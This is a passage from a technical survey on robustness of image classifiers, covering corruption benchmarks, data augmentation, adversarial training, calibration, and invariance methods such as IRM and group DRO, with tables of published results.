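where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a model has to choose between car and bus. If it gives "car" 90% on two versions of the image and 30% on the third, the sum divided by three is about 0.19. If all three answers agree, it is zero, even when they are all wrong, so AugMix also keeps the ordinary loss on the original image.

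### Common-corruption benchmarks

Researchers usually measure the benefit of data augmentation on artificially degraded test images. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the standard benchmarks, including CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) sorts the corruptions into four groups: noise, blur, simulated weather such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The usual score is the average accuracy or error over all corruptions and severities.

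Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that accuracy at the same severity level can differ between corruptions by more than 40 percentage points. At the mildest level, most ordinary models already score close to their maximum. Hu and colleagues therefore propose new levels that make different corruptions about equally hard for a standard network.

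The benchmark average also differs from an average over an operational design domain, because it gives frost the same weight as JPEG compression whether a car will operate in Norway or Singapore.

### Gains over plain training

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) compares plain training with AugMix and four other methods. RandAugment applies randomly chosen image operations. PixMix mixes in fractals and other artificial patterns. DeepAugment passes images through a second network and disturbs its internal signals. StyleAug gives images the colours and textures of other pictures. The table shows the percentage of corrupted images that each model misclassified.

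| Benchmark | Plain | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | StyleAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 30.5 | 15.2 | 19.7 | 10.6 | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 59.1 | 42.6 | 46.6 | 35.1 | 62.3 | 70.9 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 74.6 | 63.5 | 67.0 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 69.4 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 75.5 |

PixMix cut the error on CIFAR-10-C by almost two thirds. DeepAugment did not improve results on either CIFAR benchmark but was the best method on ImageNet-C. StyleAug brought no real gain on any of the four benchmarks and reduced accuracy on uncorrupted ImageNet images from 69.5% to 54.4%.

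Some of the improvement is ordinary generalisation, because AugMix also reduced the error on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 9.8% to 4.4%. The additional error due to corruption fell from about 21 percentage points to 11.

Yoo and Yoon found that AugMix gave no gain on ImageNet-C, which is surprising because Mintun and colleagues found that it reduced the error from 58.1% to 49.2%. Mintun and colleagues used a larger network, while Yoo and Yoon shortened the training and ran it only once for each method on ImageNet. Any of these differences might explain the different results, so a developer cannot assume that a published gain will carry over to another network or training schedule.

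Yoo and Yoon explain their results by how many altered copies lie close to the original image. They argue that training on such copies leads to solutions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. On CIFAR, DeepAugment and StyleAug produced almost no nearby copies, which fits their poor results there. But closeness is at best part of the explanation, because PixMix produced far fewer nearby copies than AugMix and still had a lower error. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produced almost equal shares of nearby copies, yet only DeepAugment helped.

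The ranking changed again on PACS, which tests models on different kinds of images: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. StyleAug had the best accuracy at 83.7%, compared with 79.8% for plain training and 64.4% for DeepAugment. None of the methods offered much protection against deliberate attack. When an attacker could change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to about 3% of the brightness range, all five models were wrong more than 99% of the time.

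### Corruptions unlike the augmentations

A developer who knows the test corruptions can easily score well by training on them, so researchers leave them out of the training alterations. Mintun and colleagues showed that this precaution is not enough. They trained models without motion blur and then tested them on it. Geometric alterations helped a great deal because overlaid, shifted copies of an image look much like blur, while colour alterations did not help.

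To study this more widely, they described each alteration by the average change it causes in a classifier's internal signals. They then measured the distance from each benchmark corruption to the nearest of 100,000 sampled training alterations. Across 512 combinations of nine basic operations, error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller. The rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions but was weak for brightness.

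Mintun and colleagues next built a benchmark of unfamiliar corruptions. They created 30 candidates, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that a plainly trained model would find both sets about equally hard. Every augmentation method they tested did worse on the new set. These are some of the error rates:

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
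| Plain | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AutoAugment uses a learned mixture of image operations, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image. Patch Gaussian's advantage over plain training shrank from 8.8 percentage points to 1.1. AugMix kept more than half of its advantage, which suggests that broader sets of alterations carry over better. Even the strongest combination in the table was uneven across the new corruptions, reducing the error by 31 points on one type of noise but by only about 2 points on "inverse sparkles".

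An augmentation can also make a model less robust to some corruptions. In the CIFAR-10 version of the new benchmark, Patch Gaussian raised the error under transverse chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that some lenses produce, from 42.9% to 59.5%. But it lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.0% to 17.0%, so a camera developer who checked only that average would have missed the problem.

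Five other robust models, which did not rely mainly on augmentation, showed no consistent loss on the new ImageNet corruptions. This supports the explanation that similarity between augmentations and test corruptions matters, since a generally harder benchmark should have hurt those models too. Because ImageNet-C has only 15 corruption types, Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like data and holding out some dissimilar types for a final test.

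More recent work by Siedel and colleagues adopts the wider test, evaluating models on both the standard and the dissimilar corruptions. They exclude from their noise augmentation any noise type used in the tests. Their method adds computer-generated images to the training data and gives some of them the style of paintings. On CIFAR-100, restyling 40–50% of the generated images gave the best results, so style transfer can help in the right proportion. They report state-of-the-art accuracies of 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. On TinyImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, accuracy was 50.9%, so the model still misclassified almost half of the images.

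None of these benchmarks includes objects from unknown classes. *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) suggests that tolerance to changes in appearance may make a model more certain about such objects. A classifier that learns to overlook large differences between cars may also overlook the differences between a car and a horse-drawn cart.

### Corruption robustness and calibration

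A safety-critical system may also use the model's confidence scores, for instance to decide when to slow down or call a human. Hu and colleagues found that mixup and related methods can improve accuracy on corrupted images while making those scores less reliable. They measured reliability by expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted predictions into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of predictions.

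Their comparison includes NoisyMix, which blends the network's internal signals, adds noise and penalises inconsistent answers. These are their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted | Calibration error, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.5% | 17.6% | 3.3% |
| Mixup | 79.3% | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| Mixup with gradient penalty | 80.8% | 7.3% | 7.5% |
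| NoisyMix | 91.5% | 20.8% | 20.2% |
| NoisyMix with gradient penalty | 91.7% | 7.8% | 8.5% |

NoisyMix was far more accurate than ordinary mixup on corrupted images, but its calibration was worse than that of plain training. Ordinary mixup improved calibration on corrupted images but worsened it on clean ones.

Most of NoisyMix's calibration error must come from underconfidence. The model is right 91.5% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 8.5 percentage points of its 20.8% error. Blended labels are a likely cause. When $\alpha = 1$, the larger share in a blend of two classes averages 75%, so training rarely rewards a confident answer. If a car slows down whenever the model's confidence drops below a fixed threshold, underconfidence would make it brake unnecessarily.

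The remedy Hu and colleagues propose is the gradient penalty that approximates worst-case training over a small Wasserstein ball. They apply it to the blended examples:

$$\hat R(f) + \rho\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_x \ell(f(\tilde x_i),\tilde y_i)\big\|_*^q\right)^{1/q}.$$

Here $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $q$ depends on the version of the Wasserstein distance. In the main experiments, which covered three mixing methods and two datasets, the penalty always reduced calibration error on corrupted images and changed accuracy on them by at most 1.5 percentage points. On clean images, however, both penalised models in the table still had more than twice the calibration error of plain training.

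Weaker mixing may be a simpler solution. In a separate set of runs on CIFAR-10-C, NoisyMix without the penalty was about 91.5% accurate at both $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 1$, but its calibration error was 4.2% at the lower strength and 21.2% at the higher. On CIFAR-100-C, the weaker setting reduced calibration error from 21.7% to 4.1% but lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. With ordinary mixup at $\alpha = 0.2$, adding the gradient penalty slightly worsened calibration on corrupted images. These results come from a single random seed and one family of networks, so small differences may be due to chance.

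### Augmentation for a known shift

Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive-CaRe*, a paper on predicting medical outcomes, that routine alterations such as rotation and noise often do not reflect the causes behind the data, and so fail under distribution shift. With the portable X-ray scanner, for example, rotating every image does not remove the look the scanner gives it, so that look still predicts illness in all the altered copies.

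Defenders of augmentation can reply that developers should choose alterations based on what they know about the application. A developer who knows about the scanner can randomly give each image the look of either machine, whether or not the patient is ill, so that the look no longer predicts the label. Similarly, in the delivery experiment by Enders and colleagues, randomising item locations did far more for robustness than a stronger weight penalty. Developers may need only a few altered examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of two corruptions, the error on one of them stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. Adding dissimilar alterations also did little harm, so a developer can combine targeted alterations with a broad set.

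This approach requires detailed knowledge of the shift. Take a pedestrian detector that will have to work in fog. The developer needs to know how fog changes an image, and a uniform grey veil is a poor imitation. In a standard model, an object with brightness $J$ at distance $d$ appears with brightness

$$I = e^{-\beta d}J + (1-e^{-\beta d})L,$$

where $L$ is the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ is its density. With $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 74% of their contrast and one 100 metres away keeps only 5%. Simulating this requires the distance to every object in the image, which an ordinary photograph does not record.

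The developer needs a realistic range for $\beta$, which must be measured where the vehicle will operate. The label must also remain correct after the alteration. If the simulated fog hides a pedestrian completely, keeping the label "pedestrian" trains the detector to guess from the background. Mirroring an image usually leaves the label "pedestrian" correct, but it turns a "keep left" sign into "keep right".

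Finally, the developer needs evidence that the simulation resembles real fog, which may also come with a wet lens and headlight glare. Mintun and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed about whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to real ones. They suggest that it does so only when the model represents the two similarly. Testing on images from the same fog simulator cannot show whether it does, so the developer needs footage of real fog.

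## Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for harmful alterations to the training examples instead of choosing them at random, as data augmentation does. For each example, it looks for the alteration within a stated limit that raises the loss the most, then trains the model on the result. This protects the model much better than augmentation does against alterations within the limit, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the protection extends unevenly to other kinds of alteration.

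### Why small changes can flip an answer

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give the wrong answer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) notes that most neural networks tolerate a lot of random noise, yet for virtually any image that a network classifies correctly, some barely visible change will flip the answer.

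In a linear classifier, small changes chosen by an adversary can move the score much further than random changes of the same size. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and every number changes by 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.017. If each change has the sign that does the most harm, they move it by 0.96, about 55 times as much.

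### The objective and one training step

Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses near each example:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the alteration, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number in the input, and $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the permitted ball. This limit applies to each example separately, unlike the limit in a Wasserstein ball.

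For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution, in which the worst-case perturbation reduces the margin from $m$ to $m - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. In the earlier example with a single feature of $\pm 1$, an adversarial radius of 0.5 therefore only halves the margin, and the classifier stays correct until the radius reaches 1.

For a deep network, finding the exact maximum is generally impractical, so the training program approximates it by climbing the loss in small steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use a common version in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*:

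1. Take a training image and add a small random change within the limit.
2. Calculate whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the loss.
3. Move every number by 2/255 in the harmful direction.
4. If a number is now more than 8/255 from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten moves.
6. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, keeping the original label.

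For example, a value of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255 can end up between 92 and 108. If it starts at 103 and raising it keeps increasing the loss, it moves to 105, then 107, and stops at 108. With this search, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Taking a single large step takes less computation but can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a model trained this way with a radius of 16/255 that classified 74.6% of unaltered images correctly but had zero accuracy under a strong attack.

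### TRADES: a penalty on the change in output

Plain adversarial training uses only altered images. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for changing the answer within the ball:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(x_i)\,\|\,p_w(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

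Here $p_w(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities, and KL is the same measure of difference that AugMix uses. A larger $\beta$ favours stability over ordinary accuracy.

Suppose one model gives the correct class 90% probability on the original image but only 60% on the worst altered copy. Its ordinary loss is 0.11 and its KL term is 0.23. A second model gives the correct class 70% on both, so its ordinary loss is 0.36 and its KL term is zero. With $\beta = 1$, the first model has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.36. With $\beta = 5$, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the first model's total rises to 1.24 while the second's stays at 0.36.

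The two terms correspond to two kinds of error. A model can fail on an altered image because it was already wrong about the original, or because the alteration flipped a correct answer. The best model trained by Bartoldson and colleagues was wrong on 6.3% of unaltered test images, and attacks flipped a further 20.0%, leaving a robust accuracy of 73.7%. The KL term targets only the flips and does not use the label, so it does not penalise a model for being consistently wrong.

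### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training has its own form of overfitting, called robust overfitting. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes it as a fall in robust accuracy on test data while the training loss keeps falling and accuracy on unaltered images stays stable. A developer who tracks only accuracy on unaltered validation images will therefore miss it.

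Early stopping can limit the damage if the developer runs attacks on the validation set and keeps the version with the highest robust accuracy. Weight averaging smooths out the later stages of training. Bartoldson and colleagues keep a running average that combines 99.5% of its previous value with 0.5% of the current weights, so it mainly reflects the last few hundred updates.

More data addresses the cause more directly. The model has to fit a whole ball around each image, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Developers can add artificial images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into pictures step by step. Huang and colleagues call this arguably the most effective remedy so far. Their comparison includes these models, trained and tested with a radius of 8/255:

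| Artificial images | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The table does not isolate the effect of the data because the networks and training lengths also differ. In one comparison that changed only the training length, doubling it with 1 million artificial images raised robust accuracy from 63.4% to 64.0%, with no sign of the late decline.

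### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training often report accuracy on unaltered images without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 robust models. The last column below gives the average difference from an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, where a published figure exists.

| Test | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy | Difference from ordinary model |
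|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value by 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, each value by 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The differences in the second and third rows are based on only 9 or 10 models. Bunzel also took the ordinary accuracies from published sources instead of training matched pairs, so different training recipes may explain part of the gap. In a wider comparison that included closely related architectures, only two robust models did better than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

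Some of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues which concluded that the trade-off is inherent and not just a result of poor training. In a simplified example, one strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 90% of the time, while 1,000 independent weak features each have an average of only 0.1 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can move every feature by 0.2 can reverse the average and make the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

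More data would not change that choice, because it follows from the features. On real images, however, the two accuracies can improve together, as they did in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Part of the gap there may come from too little data or too small a network.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained near 70% when ordinary accuracy was almost perfect. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on artificial images of varying quality, and then fitted formulas that predict the loss. For perfect artificial data, one of them has the form

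$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but $E$ remains.

Using these formulas to choose a more efficient combination of model and data, they reached 73.71% in 2024 on AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attack methods. This was about 3 points above the previous record. The training set included 300 million artificial images. The formulas predicted a ceiling near 90% even with perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record model needed, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the models they trained.

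GPT-4 and three members of the research team then labelled the 2,629 altered test images, out of 10,000, that the record model still got wrong. On average, the people were 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did with high confidence. For about 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong label as the model. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%.

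The exact count is uncertain because there were only three human raters, all from the team. The attacks targeted the network, so 90.5% does not measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them. The agreement with the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. Still, the trial gives good reason to think that a radius of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images.

This affects training as well as testing. If an alteration turns a picture of a cat into a recognisable dog, keeping the label "cat" trains the model to ignore a real difference. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training can also produce invalid images. Spratling cites studies in which greater adversarial robustness made classifiers less sensitive to genuine changes of class and worse at rejecting unknown classes.

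### Results since 2024

In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, still ranked the 73.71% model first. A modified version called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under a stronger test. Attack tests in general can overestimate robust accuracy, because failing to find a harmful alteration does not prove that none exists.

Huang and colleagues came close to the record with far fewer artificial images. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on 50 million such images and encouraged its internal signals to match those of a diffusion model. It reached 72.0% robust accuracy, and its 95.1% accuracy on unaltered images was higher than the record model's 93.7%.

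Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure, 76.6%, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* for a network of coupled oscillators trained without adversarial examples. The network starts from a random internal state each time it runs, so they used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. They caution that the result is not directly comparable with RobustBench, which excludes defences that rely on such randomness because, as Huang and colleagues explain, attacks adapted to them often succeed. Habibi and colleagues ran several checks for this problem, but their result does not yet establish a new record.

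### Protection depends on the distance and the radius

Robust accuracy is always measured at a particular perturbation radius. The transformer that Huang and colleagues trained with a radius of 8/255 correctly classified 95.1% of unaltered images, 91.7% at a radius of 2/255 and 72.0% at 8/255. The training objective does not require the model to resist perturbations beyond the training radius, but training with a larger radius reduces accuracy. In one series from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, raising the radius from 2/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.0% to 58.4%, and robust accuracy from 76.1% to 25.9%.

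The choice of distance matters as much, because a limit on one distance can allow changes that a limit on another forbids. A limit of 0.5 on straight-line distance allows one number in an image to change by 0.5, which is 16 times the usual per-number limit of 8/255. But it forbids changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, which the per-number limit allows, because that moves the image a straight-line distance of 1.7.

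Huang and colleagues trained models under only the first limit and tested them under both. Under the limit used in training, robust accuracy was 7.3 points higher for the model trained with 50 million artificial images than for the one trained with 1 million, but under the straight-line limit it was only 3.1 points higher. A change to the larger model's architecture then raised its robust accuracy by 0.4 points under the training limit and lowered it by 1.1 points under the straight-line limit. A developer who tested only under the training limit would have counted that change as an improvement.

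Changes to a few pixels can be even more damaging. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) found that models trained for either of these limits did poorly on CIFAR-10 images when 20 of the 1,024 pixels were altered.

Many natural changes lie far outside all these limits. Shifting an image by one pixel can turn black into white along a sharp edge, a change of 255 brightness levels where the usual limit allows 8. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work showing that leading image models are vulnerable to shifts and rotations. Fog also exceeds the limits. In the fog model from the discussion of augmentation, fog with a brightness of 200 raises the apparent brightness of an object 10 metres away from 60 to about 96.

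There is mixed evidence that adversarial training helps a model cope with such changes by giving it more useful features in general. Spratling reviews earlier studies in which many defences against attack did not improve robustness to common corruptions. According to Huang and colleagues, adversarial training typically makes a model less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on broad patterns of light and dark. This should help with fine-grained noise but could hurt in fog, which alters those broad patterns.

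### Do small attacks matter for safety?

One could argue that attacks using small pixel changes have little to do with safety. Fog, dirt and sensor noise do not depend on a model's weights, so they are unlikely to alter an image in the ways that affect the model most. Someone who wants to make a self-driving car fail can cover a road sign instead of adjusting thousands of pixels by 3%. The loss of accuracy on ordinary images from adversarial training, however, affects every journey.

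Adversarial training reduces overall errors only if attacks are common enough to outweigh its loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The record model scores 93.7% on unaltered images and 73.7% under attack, while the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5% on unaltered images. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the record model makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacked. Few driving systems are likely to face attacks that often. But this rough calculation counts all mistakes equally, and an attacker can choose the moment when a mistake is most dangerous.

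The main reply is that attacks reveal instability that ordinary tests miss. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that a network's decision boundary can be far from an image in most random directions but very close in a few, which tests with random noise would almost never find. If a barely visible change makes a detector miss a pedestrian, the developer cannot assume that similar images will produce similar outputs, and an assurance argument that relies on this assumption has a gap.

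The gap is more serious if changes in operation ever resemble the harmful directions. A developer can check this by comparing the model's answers on consecutive video frames, or on repeated photographs of the same scene in slightly different light. Frequent flips would show that the instability matters even without an attacker. If there are none, the small attacks are mainly a security concern, although the test could miss rare flips. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no flip exists within a given ball, but that proof also depends on the chosen distance and radius.

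## Penalties for differing behaviour across environments

Augmentation and adversarial training require the developer to specify in advance which changes the model should tolerate. A developer with data from several hospitals, cities or cameras can instead penalise the model for depending on whatever differs between them. In favourable cases, this removes shortcut features that plain training would keep. On standard benchmarks, however, these penalties have rarely done much better than plain training. Group-robust training, a related method, has produced the clearest gains, but it works only if the developer already knows the shortcut and has labelled it.

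### What each penalty holds constant

Suppose a developer has X-rays from two hospitals. In one, 90% of the patients scanned with the portable machine are ill, and in the other 60% are. In the pooled data, the look of a portable scan helps predict illness. Keeping the hospitals' data separate shows that the strength of this link varies, so it may well differ again in a third hospital. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that the common practice of shuffling the data together destroys this information.

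Let $R_e(f)$ be the average loss in training environment $e$. The methods all have the form

$$\min_f \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) + \lambda\,D(f),$$

where $D(f)$ measures how differently the model behaves in the $m$ environments. They disagree about which kind of difference matters.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, treats the model as a representation $\Phi$ of the input with a classifier on top. It looks for a representation for which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. A given score should then mean the same thing everywhere. Since this is hard to compute, the practical version multiplies the model's output by a number $w$ and checks whether moving $w$ away from 1 would lower the loss in any environment:

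$$D_{\text{IRM}} = \sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

Risk variance, or V-REx, is a simpler penalty that David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020. It holds the loss itself constant:

$$D_{\text{V-REx}} = \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the network's internal features and ignores the labels. With $\mu_e$ for the mean of the features in environment $e$ and $C_e$ for their covariance, one version of the penalty is

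$$D_{\text{CORAL}} = \sum_{i<j}\Big(\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2 + \|C_i-C_j\|^2\Big).$$

An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. A quantity $y$ equals its cause $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ equals $y$ plus noise of variance 1. One could think of $x_1$ as rainfall, $y$ as the height of a river and $x_2$ as the number of flood warnings. Both $x_1$ and the noise in $y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction within an environment is

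$$\hat y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_2,$$

so plain training puts more than 90% of the weight on the flood warnings. It will fail if the authorities change their policy on issuing them.

The rule $\hat y = x_1$ would still work after that change. IRM's penalty on it is zero, because no rescaling would improve it in either environment. But its squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx penalises it. CORAL penalises it too, because the variance of $x_1$ differs. V-REx therefore suits environments that are equally difficult, while CORAL suits those with a similar mix of cases. A specialist clinic and a general screening programme see different mixes of cases, so forcing their features to match could remove the signs of the disease.

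### How IRM drops a shortcut from coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits. The label says whether the digit is below 5 or not, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that uses only the shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. These are the accuracies they report:

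| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain, with colour removed | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Plain training relied on colour because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. IRM could detect that colour was unreliable because a red image had the higher label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single score for "red" was right in both. Shape was equally reliable in both environments. Compared with plain training, IRM's accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower in training and almost 50 points higher in the test.

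V-REx can detect this shortcut as well, since a model that uses only colour makes twice as many errors in one environment as in the other. CORAL may miss it because half of the images are red in each environment, so the features of such a model have the same distribution in both.

### When IRM keeps the shortcut

Small changes to the example can make IRM fail. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to two inputs, shape and colour. They made shape the stronger clue, correct 90% of the time, while colour was correct 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. They calculated the exact solutions, so a small sample or poor optimisation cannot explain the failure.

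| Training | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Full IRM | 0.18 |
| Plain | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 |

The practical version did worse than plain training because it checks only whether rescaling all the outputs together would help. The resulting model is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree, and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel in each training environment, so the penalty is zero even though the model still uses colour. In the test environment, colour usually contradicts shape, so the errors no longer cancel.

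All three trained models in the table follow shape when the cues conflict, so each classifies 90% of the test images correctly. Their confidence is still impaired, which matters for a system that acts on it. Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM is extremely sensitive to sampling, because a truly invariant rule can appear to vary slightly in a finite dataset.

Another variant of the digits gave each label two colours. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes two ways of dividing these images into environments. One of them used a 60:40 ratio between a label's two colours in the first environment and 40:60 in the second. IRM did no better than plain training with either division, whereas removing the colour worked perfectly. A developer who knows that colour is the shortcut may therefore not need IRM.

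The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ways of choosing the settings for models trained on the coloured digits, with each of the three environments in turn as the test. When the settings were chosen using validation images from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy and plain training 52.0%. When they were chosen using images from the test environment, IRM reached 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. This is because, in the original task, a model that uses colour gets about 85% of the ordinary validation images right and one that uses shape gets only 75%, so validation accuracy favours settings that keep the shortcut. In real use, the developer has no images from the unknown environment to correct this.

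### Group-robust training and the waterbirds

A developer who can identify the shortcut can address it directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied it with a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut.

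The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. If $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_w\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big).$$

The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the four groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A model with a low loss on all four groups therefore keeps a low loss however common each group becomes, even on a test set that consists entirely of waterbirds on land. Every training image must have a group label, but the trained model can classify new images without one.

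Group DRO can have little effect on a large network. If the network fits every training example almost perfectly, the loss is close to zero in every group, so the average and maximum group losses are both close to zero. Ordinary training therefore already brings the network near the optimum for group DRO. The network may fit the 56 waterbirds on land only by memorising them, which does not help it classify new ones.

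Sagawa and colleagues tested this on the waterbirds dataset and two others. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a network can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. With the standard settings, all the networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

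| Regularisation | Objective | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average loss | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 | Average loss | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
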